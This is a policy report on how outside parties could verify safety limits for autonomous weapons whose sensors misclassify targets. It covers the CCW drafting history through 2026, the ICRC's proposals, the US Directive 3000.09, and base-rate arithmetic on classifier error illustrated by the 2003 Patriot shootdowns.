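# Verifiable Safety Limits for Autonomous Weapons with Unreliable Sensors

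## Autonomous weapons, sensor errors and kinds of limit

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The person chooses what kind of target it should attack, and usually where and for how long it will search. The weapon's sensor readings then determine which object it hits and when. Sensors are sometimes wrong, so it is important to know whether a safety rule for the weapon still holds when they are.

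That definition is close to the one the US Department of Defense uses. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars hold some version of it. It doesn't require artificial intelligence, so a landmine qualifies. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for most purposes, since it could also include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. The breadth is mostly helpful for thinking about sensor error, because a pressure plate and a neural network can both respond to the wrong thing. Narrow definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

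Governments have now agreed on a description close to the standard view. Experts meeting under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a working description by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, confirmed this at a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The description depends on what a weapon can do. The chair explained that the designer's purpose makes no difference, according to the UN's automatic transcript of a session held hours before the adoption. He also distinguished between soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, and soldiers who give the weapon a category, such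 as "tanks", and leave it to find the members. A weapon that works the second way remains within the description.

Many automated military systems are not autonomous weapons, such as a drone that steers itself but needs a person to choose the target, or software that only recommends targets to a commander.

### One attack from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, a unit wants to destroy enemy armoured personnel carriers and has a loitering munition. This is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on.

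Before launch, people load a target profile, the stored pattern of shape, heat, radar return or movement that triggers an attack when the sensors report a match. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines it as "the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". The profile for a personnel carrier might combine an infrared outline with a range of speeds. The unit also sets a search area and a time, then activates the weapon.

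No human has to approve the steps that follow. The munition's sensors measure the ground below, and its software compares each reading with the profile. In newer weapons, a classifier does this. A classifier is a program that assigns what the sensors detect to a class, often after training on many example images. If there is a match, the munition dives and the warhead explodes; otherwise, it keeps circling.

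Some weapons run through a longer sequence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted, searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the cycle. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) uses it to argue that "target selection" is a shared job in which people choose the category and the machine finds the instance. That division also creates risk. The people who launched the munition know they asked for a personnel carrier, but they do not know which one it will hit, or whether it will hit a personnel carrier at all. *Article 36 Podcast episode 2* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) describes target profiles as patterns of sensor information that are "supposed to match" an intended target,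 but the match can be wrong.

### Weapons already in service

Armies and navies have used weapons of this kind for decades. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in defence guns such as the Phalanx, and active protection systems, which sit on a vehicle and shoot down incoming rockets. A mine has about the simplest target profile possible, because it goes off when something is heavy enough or close enough.

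Apart from mines, militaries have mostly kept these weapons under tight restrictions. They typically aim the weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or behind barriers, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. Many of the weapons do not move. Armies were far less careful with mines, and the results were bad enough that most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

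The ICRC sees military restraint weakening as armed forces bring AI into targeting and become interested in more kinds of targets and locations. The technology has also changed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals and behaves predictably, with recent weapons built around machine learning. Its examples include Russia's Lancet, which reportedly uses AI to choose targets and has been widely used in Ukraine.

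A strike in July 2026 shows where this may be heading, though the public evidence is thin. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators reportedly steered the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then picked the exact target, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. If that account is right, the sensors may not have failed, and the drone may have hit what its users hoped it would.

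### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its duties matter most here.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
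- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A tank or a missile is a military objective by nature, however it is being used at the time. A hotel is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only while troops are staying in it, provided that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

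### Three ways to hit the wrong thing

The most familiar error is mistaking a protected object for a target. Engineers call this misclassification, meaning that the machine detects something but assigns it to the wrong class. If the weapon then attacks, the result is a false engagement, which is an attack on something that is not a lawful target, caused by a sensing or classification error. Learned classifiers are prone to misclassification in unfamiliar surroundings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the scenario of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call such models brittle because performance can drop quickly after changes that a person would think irrelevant.

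Some errors come from the target profile rather than the classifier. The ICRC imagines a weapon designed to target the repurposed utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive, in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Even if the sensors measured every truck perfectly, the weapon would still attack civilians, because nothing in the profile distinguishes their trucks from the soldiers'. By contrast, a merchant ship is much less likely to trigger a weapon built to recognise a particular military submarine. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by feeding the sensors false signals, which is one reason the ICRC considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

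A weapon can also correctly identify a personnel carrier but fail to detect a person standing next to it. This is a failure of hazard perception, the sensing of whatever makes the weapon's next action dangerous, above all people and civilian objects within reach of harm. A target profile describes the thing to hit and need not describe anything around it, so a weapon could in principle recognise tanks flawlessly and have no hazard perception. Legally, this is mainly a matter of proportionality and precautions. The difficulty for the user is that the number of people near the target depends on when and where the weapon strikes, which nobody knows at activation.

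A target can still match the weapon's target description after it has stopped being lawful to attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. This is only loosely a sensing error, because the sensors identify the bus correctly but cannot detect the change in its legal status. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands has become protected, but the ICRC warns that to a sensor the movement could resemble that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

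Better equipment helps with some of these problems more than others. More varied training data should reduce misclassification, and extra sensors might detect the bystander, but neither helps much with the bus. This is a large part of why the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which will still be military objectives an hour later.

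### Limits that need the classifier and limits that do not

A perception-dependent limit is a rule that a weapon can follow only if it recognises objects correctly, such as "Do not attack civilian vehicles". If the classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier, the weapon attacks the bus and its log records a strike on a troop carrier, so nothing in the log shows that the rule was broken.

A physical limit is a ceiling on speed, energy, area, time or number of attacks that holds whatever the classifier reports. For example, a munition with a single warhead can attack only once. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a target, the munition may well hit the bus, but it cannot make a second attack.

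A hypothetical munition with one small warhead and a twenty-minute battery illustrates what such ceilings can do. Misclassification can cause at most one false engagement. A bystander beyond the reach of the blast is safe whether or not any sensor detected them. The bus's status can change only within those twenty minutes, whereas a weapon that waited for a week would leave a week for it to change. The ICRC makes the general point that such changes become more likely and larger in scale as an operation lasts longer and covers a larger area. The ceilings limit the damage, by an amount that depends entirely on their values, but they do not prevent the first wrong strike.

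The ICRC proposes both kinds of limit, though it does not use these two names. It wants restrictions on the type of target, which depend on the weapon recognising targets. It also wants restrictions on duration, geographical scope and number of strikes, which designers can build as physical limits. Its proposal to use the weapons only where civilians are absent fits neither kind neatly, because it relies on the commander's perception rather than the weapon's.

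A limit that holds regardless of the classifier's output can still fail for other reasons. If a weapon uses satellite navigation to stay within its area, misidentifying a bus will not send it over the boundary, but a false position signal might. A limit set by battery life does not depend on any signal.

A weapon with good physical limits does not automatically comply with the law. In the ICRC's reading, commanders must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, across the whole area and the whole period. They can be satisfied of this only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. On this view, physical limits make the legal judgement possible but do not replace it. The ICRC says that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not on its own satisfy the duty to take precautions.

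Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the particular object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before the weapon has found that object. If he is right, some of the checking has to happen after activation, when there may be no human observing the target, and limits on time or number cannot replace that checking. Physical limits therefore seem to leave a real gap, at least for targets whose status can change.

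### Who checks, and what they can see

An outside party is anyone other than the weapon's owner or maker who checks a limit, such as a treaty body, another state or an independent testing laboratory. Existing law does little to help outside parties check limits. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review the legality of new weapons, but each state reviews its own weapons.

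Software is the hardest part to inspect because it is a military secret and often a commercial one, and some governments want it to stay secret. At the September 2026 session, according to the UN transcript, Turkey said that nothing in the experts' report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. The chair agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation asked to speak.

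Access would solve only part of the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the models inside AI-based weapons are partly opaque, so even an auditor with the files may not be able to tell with much confidence why a model decided as it did. Engineers also update the software, and an inspector who approved one version knows rather little about a later one.

Outsiders usually have even less information after an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always reveal how far people were involved in a given strike. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could identify the computer from the wreckage as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, but Outlook India reports only that the software "appeared to use visual recognition". An inspector with an intact weapon would face a similar imbalance, because counting warheads and measuring a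 battery are ordinary engineering tasks, while predicting how a classifier will label an unfamiliar bus is not.

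## What states and humanitarian bodies ask for

Outside parties can check compliance with a demand only if it specifies something they can observe. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether a weapon stops searching after thirty minutes, but a rule that lets it search for as long as the situation allows requires a judgment that two honest people could make differently. Governments, the Red Cross and campaigners have made both kinds of demand, often in the same paragraph.

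### The Red Cross's two tiers

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. It set out this position in May 2021 and, as Anews reports, repeated the core of it in November 2026.

One ban proposed by the ICRC would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. To check compliance, an outside party would need test results from varied conditions, including how often the weapon responded differently to nearly identical scenes. Even with good results, compliance could be disputed, because the ICRC gives no numerical threshold for predictability. Predictability also depends on where the weapon can go. A munition with an erratic classifier has fairly predictable effects if it cannot leave an empty square kilometre of desert, but very unpredictable effects over a town.

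The other ban would cover weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty wording against weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people in some other way. An inspector could check a simple profile by reading it. A learned classifier may contain no readable description of a person, so the inspector would have to test the weapon by putting heated dummies in front of its sensors. Such tests can show that a weapon responds to people but can't rule it out.

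The ICRC gives several reasons for this ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces to start using such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Finally, it notes that armed groups have acquired, modified and misused other weapons. The ban would not protect a person standing beside a tank, because weapons that target tanks would still be legal.

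For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would restrict the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which commanders may use them. It would also require that people can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. Duration and area are the easiest of these to check, if the user has declared a maximum. It is much harder to check that no civilians were present. An investigator could ask for the surveillance images the commander had before launch, but these would only show whether it was reasonable to believe that civilians were absent.

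Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants two bans and a set of restrictions. According to Anews, the bans would cover weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The second ban would be difficult to check because no instrument measures meaningful control. In November 2026, the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The three groups are worried about indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and nobody being accountable for unlawful attacks.

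### Where the limits on use came from

The limits on area and time began as a legal argument. In *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 paper for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Maya Brehm argued that people must limit each attack in space and time. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack, and somebody has to assess it. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a whole province for a month and calls that a single attack. Nobody could honestly estimate proportionality for everything the weapon might find. Tighter limits would make the attack small enough for a person to assess.

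Three years later, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC turned this kind of reasoning into a practical list of measures. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) groups the measures by what people control. People can set the weapon's "parameters of use", which include the type of target, the duration, the area and any mechanism that shuts the weapon down. They can also control the surroundings, by choosing places without civilians or by putting up barriers and warnings, and they can supervise the weapon after launch and step in. The ICRC's 2021 position contains nearly the same measures.

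Governments soon accepted part of the list. In 2023 the CCW's expert group adopted a report calling for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### The December 2025 text

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a shared draft, which its chair, In den Bosch, revised as delegations argued. The version of 18 December 2025 is public as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Delegates accepted its wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until they agreed on all of it.

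Under this draft, no state may use an autonomous weapon if it cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. States "should" also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph III.7 contains five measures for doing so:

- 7A: People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- 7B: The users can anticipate and control the effects, partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
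- 7C: The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- 7D: People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- 7E: The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

Measure 7B comes closest to what an engineer could test, but it gives no values for the quantities it restricts. A state could let a swarm of drones search 5,000 square kilometres for a week and make up to 400 attacks, and it would still have restricted the duration, area and number of engagements. An inspector could confirm that all three limits hold but would have no basis in the text for calling them too high. The drafters probably could not have agreed on figures that suit both a ship's defensive gun and a loitering munition, but they could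 have required each state to declare its own. The December text does not require this.

Checking 7C would mean comparing the settings before and after launch. This is feasible for a drone that returns, but a munition that explodes usually destroys its own memory. An inspector could instead confirm before launch that the software cannot rewrite the settings. The word "significantly" would still leave room for dispute over small changes.

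The "and/or" in 7D means a state could comply with either a remote off switch for the operator or a battery that runs flat. The switch needs a working radio link and somebody paying attention. An enemy can jam the link but can't do much to prolong the battery, so a state that relies on the switch alone could meet the measure with a safeguard that fails in the conditions where it is most needed.

Measure 7E combines a perimeter with a rule that the weapon attack only military objects. Testers can check whether a weapon crosses the perimeter, because that depends on its position, but to meet the rule, the weapon has to recognise those objects. The phrase "military objects" is also looser than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature", although the ICRC treats 7E as an earlier form of the restriction it wants.

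The rest of the December text covers legal reviews, testing with realistic simulations, training, and investigations after incidents. Each state would carry these out itself. States would share information about their legal reviews voluntarily, and could withhold it to protect national security or commercial secrets.

### The July 2026 draft

A new rolling text followed on 5 June, and the chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to the list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Paragraph 36 of the July draft replaced III.7. According to Bonnie Docherty's speech to the group, published by Human Rights Watch as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the paragraph still covered a responsible chain of command; restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements; human control over any change of mission;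 and a way to deactivate the weapon.

The draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC objected that this loss, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, "significantly undermine[s]" the draft, and proposed a short clause to restore the restriction. Without it, in the ICRC's view, the text would do little more than repeat existing law. The ICRC still urged governments to adopt the draft and negotiate from there. Human Rights Watch did too, and said that a ban on targeting people and references to human rights law could be left to the negotiations.

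Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft also added a requirement that the operation of an autonomous weapon meet standards of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. None of these four words is in the December version. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, people at an online consultation in January had noticed that most of them were missing.

In plain terms, users should know beforehand how the weapon will behave, and it should behave the same way each time. After an incident, investigators should be able to reconstruct what happened and find out why the weapon chose its target. Outside parties could check the first two requirements by repeating trials and the other two by examining recorded data, though someone would have to decide whether an explanation was good enough.

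The value of those trials would depend on the test conditions, since a classifier that is consistent on a firing range can still fail in a smoky street. In the debate of 2 September, available as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico's delegate argued that tests must reproduce the unpredictability of real combat.

### The last days of drafting

In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, with a day and a half left. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his explanation of the changes. He had deleted a paragraph on the manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and he thought "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.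 It was a loss for verification, because inspectors can look for a stockpile in peacetime but can't find a breach of a ban on use until somebody has used the weapon.

Delegates also spent days debating word order. *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean article in OhmyNews by a campaigner who attended, explains two of these disputes.

One disagreement concerned the definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes an exception for attacks on "the specific group of targets" that soldiers have chosen. Pakistan wanted "group of specific targets" instead. It feared that soldiers could call everyone who matched a profile a specific group, so that the weapon would fall outside the definition and none of the limits would apply. The ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh agreed with Pakistan, but the original wording stayed. In the UN transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch distinguishes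 between a formation that soldiers have identified and a category that the weapon searches for itself. This distinction answers Pakistan's concern for now, but a government that wanted the wider exception could still argue for it from the wording.

The other dispute was over the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Egypt objected that control means little without judgement, and that a state might read the new order as allowing it to meet its duty just by fitting a safety device to a machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the old order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred the new one.

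Egypt's worry applies directly to physical limits, since a timer is this kind of safety device. Ireland and Norway secured a sentence that partly addresses it, requiring humans to judge what measures IHL requires and then carry them out, however they exercise control. On that reading, fitting a timer is not enough, because someone must also decide that a setting of, say, twenty minutes is lawful for the particular attack.

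### What survived in the final report

Delegates finished in a closed meeting at about three in the morning on 5 September, but the report is dated 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law more broadly.

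The four technical words must have been removed very late, because on 3 September the chair was still defending a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not accept as agreed concepts. Those terms were almost certainly these four. He said he had kept the paragraph because it was so important to many other delegations.

The clause barring a weapon from changing its own mission parameters seems to have disappeared from the report on the final night. Turkey had put its interpretation of the clause on record that afternoon. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France said the report still lacked limits on such changes, legal reviews for modified weapons, the technical characteristics of tests, and the practical side of accountability, according to the UN transcript.

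It is less clear what happened to the limits on duration, area and number of engagements. They were probably still in the draft on 3 September. That day the chair told delegates that he had split one of the control measures in two and kept all of it. He also said that part of the paragraph essentially followed the 2023 report, which has a similar list of limits.

Accounts of the final version differ on how much specific guidance it kept. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and OhmyNews reports that delegates deleted or weakened many of the specifics. But Italy welcomed measures that "concretely translate" the two concepts, and the chair's summary mentions "relevant measures". Human Rights Watch does not include the limits in its list of deletions. These accounts do not establish that any measurable limit survived, so the 2023 report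 is stronger evidence that states accept limits on time and area in principle.

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the outcome a significant accomplishment and singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgement.

### Two more years

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

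Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. By November nearly 100 countries were pushing for quick adoption of binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), and the ICRC cited 163 states that had called for negotiations through a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

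Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. CNA reports the verb as "elaborate". The experts may recommend during the two-year mandate that the instrument become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both seem fair. After more than a decade of discussion, the CCW will draft an instrument, but the conference created no new obligation for governments to limit how long or where an autonomous weapon operates, or how many attacks it makes.

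### Why some states oppose binding rules

Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. According to the UN transcript, its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions beyond it. He said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. Russia accepts that human control is important but thinks each state should choose its own form of control.

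The argument about reduced harm could be right for some weapons. A munition that reliably recognises a missile launcher and hits it with a small warhead may well kill fewer civilians than an artillery barrage. Whether a given munition does so depends on its error rates, which the Russian delegate did not provide.

The United States told an earlier session that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It pointed out that states already disagree about what human control means, and argued that combining several such terms in one standard would leave more room for disagreement. It wanted the group to spell out the existing core rules in detail, along with specific measures that help states follow them.

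In September 2026 the United States added that governments are party to different treaties, so a text must accurately distinguish what is already law from what is not. It also asked for more time, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

This objection to vagueness is strong, because an outside party cannot check a standard that governments interpret differently. But it applies much more to "human control" than to a declared maximum flight time. A state that dislikes vague standards should find numerical ones easier to accept, unless it really objects to being bound at all.

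According to the UN transcript, Turkey said before the report's adoption that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and does not want to become subject to that treaty's obligations indirectly. It also said that references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

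India's delegate said that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and that states face different security realities. India wanted the expert group to keep deliberating, with time for governments to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. According to OhmyNews, South Korea wanted the safety measures to be examples that states could choose from, and asked for exceptions for research, training and countermeasures.

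China's position is harder to classify. It maintains that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with IHL, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. In September it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

CNA reports that campaigners attribute much of this resistance to Russia, the United States and other leading developers wanting more freedom to build the weapons. Mother Jones also names Israel among the arms-producing states that opposed binding rules. This motive would not make the legal arguments wrong, but it may explain why clearer wording has not persuaded these governments.

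### Why other states want them

Austria agrees that existing law applies but draws the opposite conclusion. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If Russia and Austria each decide for themselves what human control requires, both can claim to comply while their weapons behave very differently. Austria also said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues, and that governments had to work towards a concrete outcome.

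The supporters also see a gap in responsibility. IHL places its duties on states and people, and a machine cannot be guilty. In den Bosch told Reuters that some governments want new rules to close this supposed gap, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. New rules might help by requiring someone to approve the target profile, area and duration before launch, which would at least give investigators a named person and a document to start from.

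The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. In den Bosch feared that technical developments would overtake the talks. These are good reasons to act soon, though a treaty would do less to restrain a criminal group that builds its own drone than an army that buys thousands from a manufacturer.

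The supporters disagree about where to negotiate and how much must be binding. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but opposes moving the work outside the CCW, because that could leave out major military powers. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept some non-binding parts. Panama doubted whether it was worth keeping an expert group that would only repeat the last ten years of discussion. In den Bosch had mentioned in March the risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty. Such a treaty could be stricter but would not bind the states that stayed out.

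### The American rule on time and area

The United States has had a limit of this kind in its own policy since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The original version required tests to show that a weapon would complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and extended this requirement to the geographic area of the engagements. If the weapon cannot stay within these constraints, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

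An outside party could test this clause fairly well if the commander's intentions were expressed as numbers. Testers could set a boundary and a time limit, interfere with the navigation signal, and see whether the weapon stopped. Without numbers, they would have to compare the flight path with what an officer had in mind.

The directive gives outsiders no right to run such tests. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or another government. The 2023 version also allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior-level review of new autonomous weapons for urgent military need. Even so, the clause shows that the US military considers limits on time and area practical enough to require of its own suppliers. The US government's resistance in Geneva seems to have more to do with who enforces those limits.

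### Sorting the demands

The table below groups the demands by what an outside party would mainly have to examine. The drafters did not group them this way, and some clauses belong in more than one group. An outside party can check the physical quantities only if the user has declared a value. The second column shows the latest version that can be confirmed to contain each clause.

| Clause | Latest confirmed version | Mainly a matter of | Evidence that could check it |
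|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum duration | July 2026 draft | Physical quantity | Battery and timer trials |
| Limited area | July 2026 draft | Physical quantity | Range calculations; boundary trials with false position signals |
| Maximum number of engagements | July 2026 draft | Physical quantity | Count of warheads or rounds |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | December 2025 text | Physical quantity | Trials on sample weapons left to run out |
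| Deactivation by an operator | July 2026 draft | Physical quantity (time taken to stop) | Trials with a jammed or delayed radio link |
| Engagements within the intended time and area | US directive, 2023 | Physical quantity | Comparison of flight records with written orders |
| No change to time or area settings without a person | Draft of 4 September 2026 | Physical quantity | Comparison of stored settings before and after a mission |
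| Restricted types of target | July 2026 draft | Sensor performance | Classifier trials with similar-looking civilian objects |
| Military objects only | December 2025 text | Sensor performance | The target profile; the same trials |
| No targeting of people | Red Cross proposal only | Sensor performance | The target profile; trials with heated dummies |
| Predictability and reliability | July 2026 draft | Sensor performance | Repeated trials in varied conditions |
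| Traceability and explainability | July 2026 draft | Human judgement | Recorded data, and a decision on whether the explanation is adequate |
| Use only where civilians are absent | Red Cross proposal only | Human judgement | Surveillance images available before launch |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | July 2026 draft | Human judgement | The commander's written estimate and the limits behind it |
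| Responsible chain of command | July 2026 draft | Human judgement | Orders, names and training records |
| Control and human judgement | Final report, September 2026 | Human judgement | Records of who chose which measures, and why |

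## Measuring how often the sensors are wrong

Before trusting a weapon to "attack only military objects", an inspector would want to know how often it mistakes other things for military objects. To find out, testers collect sensor readings of objects they have already identified, run the classifier on those readings and count the mistakes. The resulting error rate is useful, but it was measured on one set of objects in one set of conditions, and people often draw broader conclusions from it than it can support.

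### False matches and missed detections

A false match occurs when the classifier reports a non-target as a target. The false match rate is the share of non-targets for which this happens. If testers show the classifier 1,000 civilian vehicles and it reports ten as military, the rate is 1%. A missed detection occurs when the classifier fails to report a real target, and the missed detection rate is the share of real targets it misses.

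A classifier typically gives each object a score, and engineers set a threshold that the score must reach to count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed detections. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a very low false match rate by accepting many missed detections, so testers need both rates, measured at the threshold the weapon will use in combat.

Whether a false match or a missed detection is more dangerous depends on what the sensors are looking for. When they are looking for targets, a false match can make the weapon attack a bus. But if the weapon also scans for people near the target before it strikes, a missed detection can kill a bystander.

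### How a 1% error rate can make half the strikes wrong

Suppose a hypothetical classifier recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. A weapon using it passes over a road with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The classifier identifies 9 of the military vehicles correctly and mistakes about 10 civilian vehicles for military ones. If the weapon attacked every vehicle classified as military, slightly more than half of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles, even though the classifier correctly rejects 99% of them.

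This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects present, is low. Over a front line with 100 military and 10 civilian vehicles, the same classifier would produce, on average, 90 correct matches and 0.1 false ones.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches, but it also makes the classifier miss more military vehicles. Suppose a threshold that cuts the false match rate to 0.1% leaves the classifier recognising only 60% of military vehicles. On the civilian road, it would make six correct matches and one false match, so one strike in seven would still hit a civilian vehicle.

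Laboratory tests cannot measure the base rate, because the testers choose the mix of vehicles. A commander has to estimate it from surveillance, and the estimate could be out of date within hours if families start to flee along the road. The number of errors during a mission also depends on how many vehicles the weapon passes, and therefore on the area it searches and how long it flies.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

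During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries faced a far more lopsided mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending during 30 days of fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very improbable failures could lead to a shootdown.

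The Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The system would therefore have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only missed missiles, even though Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

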